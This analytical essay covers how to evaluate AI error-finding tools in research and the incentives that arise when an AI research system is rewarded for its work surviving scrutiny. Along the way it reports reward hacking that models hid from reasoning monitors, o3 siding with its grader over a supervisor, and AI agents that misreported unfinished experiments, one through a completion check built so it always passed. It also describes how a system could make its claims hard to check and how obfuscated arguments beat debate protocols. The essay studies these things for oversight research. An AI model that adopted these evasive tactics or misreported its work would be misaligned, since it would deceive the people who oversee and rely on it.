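Xi and colleagues acknowledge that a paper may already contain a serious mistake, and that a model would unfairly lose points for ranking it above the planted one. They used peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely, but that probably helps less than they hoped, given how many mistakes checkers have found in papers from similar conferences. The benchmark tests whether a model can find one particular fatal error, but not whether the other nine passages the model picked are sound.

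### A hundred planted errors in psychology

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors ranged from wrong statistics to unsupported causal claims. The models found nearly all of the first set because the errors were so obvious. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would notice was missing.

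The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. The last column below shows the number of errors found divided by the number of comments, treating each error found as one comment.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments | Comments that match the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9% |
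| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21% |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24% |

If we treated the last column as precision, Reviewer3, a commercial tool, would rank first among the 11 systems tested, even though it found the fewest errors. GPT-5.5's best run made 441 comments that didn't match a planted error, about 44 per paper. Some may be good criticisms of the original papers and others may be nonsense. Litvak didn't check them and says that the test doesn't measure false positives.

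The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system's output mentioned that some measures might be unreported. A key drawn from published corrections would probably contain few errors like this.

Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the categories, but real errors almost certainly aren't distributed that way. One remedy Litvak considers is to have the AI systems search real papers, then divide the number of errors they flag in each category by the share of planted errors they catch in that category. Bekker and colleagues weighted flags in a similar way. Like theirs, this weighting can't account for a kind of error that no system catches, and it also requires the flags on real papers to be correct.

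### Clinical trials

The newest test has by far the highest scores. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports on an October 2026 preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California. The team tested 15 models on manuscripts from an older experiment with 607 human reviewers, and on randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of methodological error. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* adds that the older experiment dates from 2008 and used three papers with planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments.

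The human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% in the old papers and 99% in the new ones, and the weakest model found 53%. Models could have read about the 2008 errors in training, but the high score on the new papers makes memory an unlikely explanation for the result.

Two other Claude models judged the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written each one. A fixed key gives a model credit for every listed error it mentions but can't show whether the model's other criticisms are right, so a model that listed every common weakness of clinical trials would score well. The comparison with the 2008 human reviewers is also limited, because they didn't know that the papers contained planted errors and may have focused on other aspects of the work.

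| Test | What it measures | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Recall on errors that authors admitted | Precision, or recall on errors that authors deny or nobody reported |
| WithdrarXiv-Check | Recall on errors that made authors withdraw a paper, mainly in mathematics and physics | Precision, unless the AI judges are reliable |
| FLAWS | Ability to locate a planted fatal error in a machine-learning paper | Whether the other passages a model picks are faulty |
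| Litvak's psychology papers | Recall on many kinds of planted error, including omissions | Precision, or recall on the natural mix of errors |
| Clinical trials | Recall on 14 types of methodological error | Precision, or recall on other types |

### Asking experts about the unlisted flags

The most direct remedy is to have specialists judge the flags that don't match the key. They don't need to judge them all. If m is the measured precision and u is the share of unlisted flags that are real, then

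true precision = m + (1−m)·u

Tool A has 188 unlisted flags, of which 108 are real. If specialists check 50 at random and find that 29 are real, u is 58%. The estimated precision is then 6% + 94% × 58%, or about 60%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The same check would show that tool B's unlisted flags are worthless. At half an hour per flag, checking 50 flags takes 25 hours for each tool.

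Experts can be wrong too, and whether a flag is a real error is sometimes a matter of opinion, as with the disputed astrophysics flags. Experts who helped build the tool may also be too willing to accept its flags. Mixing in flags known to be false would show how often experts accept a bad one. Even perfect judgements would correct the precision but not the recall.

Asking authors and users to judge a tool's comments costs less. Google gave authors at two computer science conferences access to its tool, and 56% of 124 respondents at one and 65% of 733 at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), users voted on comments from an open-source tool, and 59% of the votes were positive. The most common complaints were about false positives and trivial criticisms. Both sets of results come from people who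 chose to respond, and an author may reject a valid criticism, or vote for a comment because it is polite. Google's figures also count authors rather than flags, so they don't show what share of the flags were correct.

AI judges cost even less, but the gap between 37% and 55% for the same flags suggests they can't replace specialists until someone measures how often the judges are right.

### Pooling flags from several tools

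Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar problem, because nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one. Since the 1990s, they have merged the top results from many search engines into a pool and asked people to judge only those. They treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

The same method works for error-finders. Specialists judge all the flags from several tools, without seeing which tool raised them, and add the real errors to the key. Suppose tools A and B found the same 12 listed errors. The pooled key then has 128 errors, the 120 that A found plus the eight listed errors that neither tool found. Measured precision is now correct for both tools, at 60% for A and 6% for B. Measured recall is 94% for A and 9% for B. This ranks the tools correctly, but both recall figures are still about three times too high because 272 errors are missing from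 the key.

Different tools find different errors. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best model found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. In Litvak's test, pooling raised the total from 71 to 93.

Those tests also show what pooling misses, but only because the researchers knew where the errors were. If Litvak's seven deletions had been natural omissions, no tool would have flagged them, and the pooled key would have looked complete without them. Pooling also puts later tools at a disadvantage, because any real errors they find outside the pool count as false positives until someone judges them.

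Pooling takes a lot of work. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Judging them all at ten minutes each would take about 600 hours. Specialists could instead judge a random sample of each tool's comments, which would give good estimates of precision but leave gaps in the pooled key.

### Comparing a paper before and after correction

Another approach avoids the need for a complete key by running a tool on two versions of the same paper, one with a known error and one without. Any other errors are usually in both versions, so they don't affect the comparison.

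Suppose two tools each flag the faulty passage in 70 of 100 papers, which gives both 70% recall against an ordinary answer key. The first tool also flags the corrected passage in 65 of them, so it is probably reacting to something other than the error, such as difficult mathematics. The second flags only five of the corrected passages, so it can tell the versions apart.

Comparing a tool's output on the flawed and corrected versions of a paper takes little more work than running the tool twice. When the errors are planted, the original paper serves as the corrected version, so anyone could run this comparison with Litvak's ten papers. Xi and colleagues describe earlier studies that compared AI reviews of papers before and after inserting errors. They point out that a change in the review score doesn't show that the model found the error, so the comparison should use specific flags.

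Comparing a tool's output on the flawed and corrected versions of a paper is harder with natural errors, because authors often change other things when they correct a paper, and some errors can't be corrected. In SPOT, the 32 errors that led to retractions probably have no corrected version. Such errors tend to be serious, so the comparison would mostly cover milder ones. The comparison also measures false alarms only in passages that once contained an error, and a tool might raise far more of them elsewhere in the paper.

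### Reporting a range

The easiest remedy is to report the lowest and highest precision the evidence allows. The lowest is the share of flags that someone has confirmed, and the highest is the share that nobody has shown to be wrong. For both tools in the first example, the range is 6% to 100%. This range is too wide to show which tool is more precise, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only 6%.

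A range of possible scores can exclude the true score if the answer key contains mistakes. *AtomCite* (2026) tests a system that checks page citations and suggests better pages. The paper describes one of its scores as a conservative lower bound, because a suggestion outside the key might still be right. But an audit found that only 60.5% of the key's alternative pages were equivalent. Some suggestions that matched the key may therefore have been wrong, so the true score could be below the stated lower bound.

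Checking even some of the flags greatly narrows the range of possible precision. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts. Its developers inserted 68 fake citations and broken cross-references into real papers, and the program found 67 of them with no false positives. They then ran all of its checks on 27 real papers, which produced 1,755 flags, and had an AI model judge 379 of the most prominent. The model rated 14% as right, 60% as wrong and 26% as uncertain. If those verdicts are correct, the precision for these flags was between 14% and 40%. The developers have since changed how the program matches references, but a user who had seen only the results for the inserted errors would not have expected most of its prominent flags to be wrong.

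## Rewarding research for surviving scrutiny

Developers who train an AI system to do research need a score for its papers, and "nobody has found an error yet" is a cheap one. Suppose the system earns 1 point for a paper if no error has come to light a year after publication, and 0 points if one has. Let π be the chance that this particular paper is wrong and d the chance that someone exposes the error before the deadline. Ignoring false flags, the paper earns on average

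expected reward = 1 − π·d

| | Sharp claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Detection probability d | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that someone exposes an error | 16% | 2.5% |
| Expected reward | 0.84 | 0.975 |

The vague claim is two and a half times as likely to be wrong as the sharp one, but it earns more. The sharp claim would earn as much only if its chance of being wrong fell from 20% to about 3%.

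Halving π has the same effect on the reward as halving d. For the sharp claim, either raises it from 0.84 to 0.92. But halving π might take another experiment, while leaving out a data file might be enough to halve d.

This can happen without the system planning it. Suppose half of its papers are sharp and half are vague, and each round of training makes each style more common in proportion to the reward it earns. After ten rounds, 82% of the papers are vague. The share with a reported error has fallen from 9.3% to 5.0%, which looks like progress, but the share that are wrong has risen from 35% to 44%. Real training is messier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

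### Ways to be hard to check

Popper wanted theories to face severe tests, and he held that a theory has more content the more results it rules out. "This drug lowers blood pressure by 8 to 12 points within six weeks" rules out most possible results, so one good trial could refute it. "This drug may support heart health in some patients" rules out almost nothing and would survive nearly any trial. Those trials wouldn't be severe tests, but a reward for surviving scrutiny would still give the vague claim a nearly perfect score.

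Even without machine training, people find ways to keep their errors from being discovered. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people argued for right and wrong answers in front of human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could say something ambiguous early on, then pick whichever meaning was convenient. Debaters could also avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

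Even a precise claim is hard to check if the data are missing. Carlisle caught very little false data without the patient records, and a system could hide errors in its papers the same way, by not releasing a data file. Longer arguments are also harder to check. A reader with time to check 20 steps has a 50% chance of reaching the one faulty step in a 40-step argument, but only a 5% chance in a 400-step argument.

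Choosing an unpopular topic lowers the chance that anyone checks the work. Some neglected topics deserve more research, but this reward would favour even those that don't. The system could also choose claims that nobody can test before the deadline. One year of data from new patients can't contradict a paper about survival ten years after an operation. Ordinary errors are often slow to surface too. A later deadline would help, but developers can't wait ten years to finish training a model.

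If the system has access to the developers' error-checker, it can also screen its own drafts, as some mathematicians may already do. The remaining errors would then mostly be ones the checker misses.

### Do trained systems respond to what is checked?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a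 supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers during training, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. A research system with this tendency would aim for papers in which nobody reports an error, and a low d achieves that just as a low π does.

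Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a measure improved while the behaviour got worse. The run, which was not part of any production model, put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent. But signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

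If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

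In the third study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents then each carried out every follow-up and wrote it up as a paper, with no time limit. Their instructions set out the rules in advance, including that the numbers in a paper must trace back to the logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

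A paper failed if it broke a single integrity rule. Even when Lee and colleagues let papers fail up to 10% of the items, only 31 passed, and six of the nine agents still had none. The choice of judge is a better reason for caution than the strict rule. GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers and also wrote the ones that did best, passing on 11 of 15, so it may have been lenient towards its own style. The study also contradicts itself, since one passage says that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent with any papers that passed, while the results table lists three such agents.

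Most of these defects would be very hard to find without the code and logs, and the agents often missed them too. The researchers inspected 64 runs by hand and found that in 58 the agent had judged its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launcher program. It then wrote a completion check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and it would have reported success no matter how many experiments were missing from the launcher.

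Together, these three studies make it plausible that rewarding papers for surviving until a deadline would produce papers that are hard to check, but none of them tests such a reward, so they can't show how large the effect would be. Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks, Google's passage is about written reasoning, and Lee and colleagues evaluated finished agents without training them. A direct test would train copies of one system against checkers of different strengths, then have specialists with full access to the files audit a random sample of each copy's papers.

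### Dividing the penalty by the chance of detection

The most obvious remedy is to make a discovered error cost more when errors of that kind are hard to discover. If the penalty is 1/d instead of 1, the expected reward becomes

1 − π·d·(1/d) = 1 − π

| | Sharp claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a discovered error | 1.25 | 20 |
| Total reward if someone finds an error | −0.25 | −19 |
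| Expected reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The reward now depends only on the chance of being right. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about fines in 1968, and Bekker and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they count each flag as 1/d wrong papers.

It also has the same weakness, because somebody has to know d. Suppose the developers think the vague claim has a 20% chance of detection when the true figure is 5%. They set the penalty at 5 instead of 20, and the vague claim's expected reward rises to 0.875, which is again higher than the sharp claim's. Any estimate above 12.5% has this effect. The system would then do best by writing papers that look easier to check than they are.

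When d is close to zero, even the right penalty is nearly useless for training. If d is 0.1%, the penalty is 1,000 points. If half the papers in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, there is a 61% chance that nobody finds any errors and every paper gets full marks. If d is zero, no penalty can work because nobody will impose it.

False flags also do more harm as the penalty grows. With a penalty of 20, a sound paper with a 1% chance of a false flag loses 0.2 points on average, as much as if it had a 20% chance of being wrong. If d were 1%, the penalty would be 100 and the sound paper would lose 1 point on average, so honest work in rarely checked fields would suffer most.

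### Random audits and credit for checked claims

Developers can avoid guessing d by having some papers audited. Suppose they choose 10% of papers at random after submission and give auditors all the files, and the auditors catch 80% of errors. Every wrong paper then has at least an 8% chance of being caught, however unpopular its topic. If only errors found in an audit count, the right penalty is 1/0.08, or 12.5 points. The developers can measure how often auditors catch errors by planting some.

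If each audit this thorough took the 24 hours Carlisle needed for one trial, auditing 100 papers out of 1,000 would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Requiring the system to keep records from the start helps. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated system that generated 166 papers, sets out an audit in which reviewers compare each paper with its code, experiment logs and raw output. They look for eight kinds of failure common in AI-written papers, including citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make.

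But even an auditor with every file can't refute a claim that is compatible with any result, so the audit must be able to deny a claim credit without showing that it is wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that the judge grading the 135 AI-written papers could mark each criterion as passed, failed or undetermined, with a justification and pointers to the evidence. A developer could reward only claims that pass.

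Under that rule, the vague claim earns nothing until the system makes it precise enough to test. If the test then catches 80% of errors, a claim with a 50% chance of being wrong earns 0.6 on average, well below the sharp claim's 0.84. The rule also reverses the incentive to withhold files. Lee and colleagues found that 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. Rewarding the absence of discovered errors would favour those gaps, but under this rule the system would lose credit for them.

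The test has to be strong, or the system will earn credit for checks like the one that reported 41 of 41 runs. Mathematics has the strongest test available, because software can check a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this software is designed to withstand a submitter who actively tries to cheat. In other fields, paying only for checked claims would push research towards questions that are quick to test. A developer who wants to know a drug's effects after ten years would have to fund that work in some other way.

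### Bounties

Developers could instead pay outsiders for each error they find, which raises d without an audit of every paper. But a critic who is paid only for errors has little reason to check papers that are unlikely to contain any. Suppose a check costs $100 of a critic's time and finds 40% of errors. If a paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, the critic has an 8% chance of being paid, so the bounty must exceed $1,250 to be worth the effort. If the paper has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the bounty must exceed $12,500.

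An unclaimed bounty could therefore mean either that critics checked the paper and found nothing or that they thought it wasn't worth checking. The ERROR project avoids this ambiguity by paying flat fees and publishing reports. But human critics would be too slow for a system that produces thousands of papers.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having a second AI system act as the critic. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which model wins. The debate is zero-sum, so the critic has an incentive to look for errors even when no human could find them.

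The human doesn't have to understand the whole paper, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about software in which the critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces through the function, the critic disputes one step, and they end up arguing about which version of a library is installed, which a person can check in a minute.

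Rewarding research for surviving scrutiny works only if the critic can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of the two must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor the number, which is extremely hard.

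The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nobody has found an error. Barnes and Christiano point out that the lack of a known mistake would be good evidence for the argument if the judge knew that the critic would have found any mistake, but often the judge can't know that.

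Some researchers conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong, either because it is short or because its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If a single faulty step in a 1,000-step argument makes the conclusion false, checking 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding that step. If the conclusion fails only when at least 250 of the steps are wrong, the same 20 checks will expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time.

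Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what each side has to do. In their protocol, the prover (Alice) breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator (Bob) states how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob set too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a human judges the last one. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

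Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point. Obfuscation therefore gains Alice almost nothing when she can't locate the flaw herself.

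Some correct arguments lose too. Bob can defeat a long argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, unless the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities can't change it much. The protocol can't tell a correct but unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but doesn't solve the original problem of telling them apart from honest ones. That is a sensible choice for safety, but a research system trained this way would avoid unstable proofs even when they were correct.

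The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be small. The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. With ρ = 4 and a debate of depth three, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of at least 1/256 of a point, although the last round alone can be worth a full point. A difference that small would be hard to see in noisy training.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

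The same three, with Brown-Cohen, have since published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI social scientist as its example. Alice says that most published papers support one of her assumptions, and puts the share at two-thirds. If most of them don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. At 25% per check, ten random checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

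If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and checking one of those 50 at random would have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the rules, Alice loses if Bob points out this fragility, so she has to find sturdier evidence or give up the claim.

In a longer debate, each round multiplies Bob's chance of catching a false claim by at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he catches it at least one time in 64, and at least one of 200 repeated debates would catch it about 96% of the time. If every claim split into 99 smaller ones in each round, checking them all would mean judging 970,299 claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgements as a black box can do substantially better.

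This nearly supplies what the 1/d penalty lacked, a minimum chance of detection that doesn't depend on a topic's popularity. The guarantee is still theoretical, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether real models would meet the usual assumptions of debate, such as equal ability and at least one truthful debater. The guarantee also assumes that the human's final judgement is correct. If Alice invented her data well enough to fool the person who checks the last claim, Bob could choose the right claim and still lose.

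## Formal proofs and rerun analyses as positive evidence

Software checks every step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. This removes a risk found in debate, where a false claim can win if the human who judges the last step gets it wrong. A formal proof can turn a theorem in which nobody has reported an error into a verified one, but somebody still has to check that the statement the software verified is the intended theorem.

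### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The process has four parts:

1. **The statement.** Someone writes the theorem in Lean. Every term in it needs an exact definition, which usually comes from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users share.
2. **The proof.** A person or an AI writes the argument. They can leave routine steps to small programs called tactics, and Lean expands the result into a long chain of elementary inferences.
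3. **The kernel.** A small program at the core of Lean checks each inference against fixed logical rules.
4. **The axioms.** Lean can list everything the proof assumes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If the author skipped a step with the placeholder "sorry", it appears in the list as an extra assumption.

Only the kernel has to be reliable. An AI can find the proof by guesswork, since the kernel will reject a bad guess. If one step in a million is invalid, the kernel is practically certain to catch it, even if no human reads the proof. The kernel could have a bug of its own, so careful users recheck important proofs with a second kernel written by other people.

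### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a definition means what a mathematician would expect. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a complete Lean proof of something that looks like it:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ 2 * n = p + q :=
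  ⟨n, n, ⟨one_dvd n, dvd_refl n⟩, ⟨one_dvd n, dvd_refl n⟩, two_mul n⟩
```

The first line defines a prime as a number divisible by 1 and itself, omitting the requirements that it be greater than 1 and have no other divisors. Every number meets this definition, so the proof just splits each even number in half, writing 8 as 4 + 4, for example. Every step is valid and the proof needs no unusual axioms, but the theorem is not about primes.

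Real mistranslations are harder to spot. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and in its natural numbers 3 − 5 is also 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a paper can mean something different in Lean. AI systems now do most of the translating, called autoformalisation, and the quality has varied a lot. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta, which supposedly formalised 26 textbooks, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts agreed that this formalisation had succeeded.

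Checking a translation takes far less reading than checking a proof, because a reader who only wants to know if the theorem is true needs to read only the statement and its definitions. When OpenAI released a set of results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it included a file listing twelve main theorems, their locations in the code and the axioms each one used. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, anyone who doubts the translation can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

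### A proved theorem with an unchecked proof

Even a perfect translation of a theorem doesn't verify the paper's proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1.

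When asked to write an incorrect proof in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid one that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is now verified, but the original written proof is still wrong. In a second example, the model was given a correct proof and replaced it with a different correct proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked at a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. The proof came as a paper and a Lean version, which don't match everywhere. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code requires m + 5, which makes it weaker, since it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves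 a different bound on a pressure term by a different method, and it is hard to say how the two bounds compare.

None of this casts doubt on the blow-up theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own lemmas throughout. Bastounis and colleagues say so, and they don't allege any mistake in the paper. The four-derivative lemma looks fine. The bound comes down to a sum of terms that shrink like 1/(1+|k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k, and that sum is finite because 3 is greater than 2. But although no one has flagged an error in the lemma, a mathematician who borrows it for a new proof is relying on something that the Lean code doesn't establish.

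These mismatches are predictable, because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, and no step compares the code with the paper. If the paper's proof is wrong, the AI has to find another one to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a specialist can still compare one lemma with its translation, and GPT-6 Astra can help. When Bastounis and colleagues told it which lemma worried them, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. They advise putting the written proofs through ordinary peer review, which seems right for anyone who wants to reuse the lemmas or the methods.

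### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. The release is a useful test of what the absence of a reported error means, because it contains some verified manuscripts and others with no reported errors, and everyone received them all on the same day.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems the model attempted at about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow. OpenAI also warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the papers on computer science and related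 subjects.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in a paper on Weil classes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. OpenAI withdrew the other two papers because they used a construction from that one. It also revised 14 more. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation.

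| After the update of 7 October | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | 300 (42%) |
| Main results without one | 419 (58%) |

The last two rows come from Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). (Quanta Magazine puts the formalised share at about a third, perhaps because it counted problems instead of manuscripts.)

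The withdrawals don't show that the three theorems are false. A sign error broke the argument about Weil classes, but the classes may still have the claimed property, and someone may find another proof. A dataset could correctly label the three papers "invalid proof", but there isn't enough evidence to label them "false claim". It would also be a mistake to count them as three discoveries, because somebody found one error and the other two papers might contain no faulty reasoning of their own. The revisions cluster similarly, since Actu Alt Plus traces 10 of the 17 affected manuscripts to two families of related results.

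Probably none of the withdrawn proofs had a Lean version. The kernel would have rejected a step with a fatal sign error, and an AI that got around the error would have had to find a valid proof of the theorem, which OpenAI could have used to repair the paper instead of withdrawing it. The exception would be a Lean version whose statement of the theorem didn't match the paper's.

### What silence says about the other 719

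The absence of discovered errors hardly matters for the 300 formalised results, because the Lean kernel has already checked the proofs. Someone still needs to compare the Lean statements with the original problems. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that they matched as of 10 October. If one statement in 50 were mistranslated, six of the 300 papers would have a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

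The risk varies from proof to proof. The release includes a 199-page paper proving that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and takes the zeta function from Mathlib, which leaves very little room for a trick, as Leech and colleagues note. A theorem that needs 50 new definitions, all written by the same AI that wrote the proof, deserves a much closer look.

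For the 419 results without a Lean proof, a day without a reported error is almost no evidence of correctness. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton expected that it would take months to go through the proofs on the list that matter in his field. The three withdrawals so far are consistent with very different error rates. If 1% of the 422 manuscripts that had no Lean proof at the start contained a fatal error, there were about four bad papers, and one is left. If 10% did, there were about 42, and 39 are left.

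The later steps in flagging an error probably work better here than at most journals. OpenAI keeps a public change log, gives a reason for each withdrawal and, in a statement reported by 金融界, promised to correct errors promptly and withdraw papers that it can't fix. It is less clear whether enough people will look for errors. The same article describes a campaign by a volunteer group of professional mathematicians. The group called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement. If many specialists ignore the manuscripts, errors will take longer to find, and the absence of a reported error will be weaker evidence that a manuscript is correct.

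Some of the papers also depend on each other. The model's 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If those two results and the argument built on them each have a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about an 86% chance.

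We also can't infer from the clean record of the formalised papers that the others are correct. The 300 may have been easier to formalise because their arguments were more complete. If OpenAI tried to formalise everything and got stuck on the rest, a missing Lean proof would even be a mild warning sign, since one reason for getting stuck is that the proof is wrong. Publishing the failed attempts would help a lot, because readers could then see which proofs OpenAI had failed to formalise and which it had never tried.

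### Old proofs and a very new one

Formalisation also gives a rare look at the errors in work that mathematicians have trusted for decades. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and no single person had fully understood its proof, which runs to many thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable by Axiom's own account. Outside experts told Quanta that they were satisfied with the work.

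The theorem held, but the papers behind it in which Axiom found errors had an average of two each. (An error rate for the literature would require the total number of papers Axiom worked through.) Specialists had used the result for generations, and the lack of a known fatal flaw was good evidence that the theorem was correct, but poor evidence that the individual steps were. Generalising from this case would be risky, because people choose to formalise theorems they already believe, and a company that failed to formalise one would be less likely to announce it.

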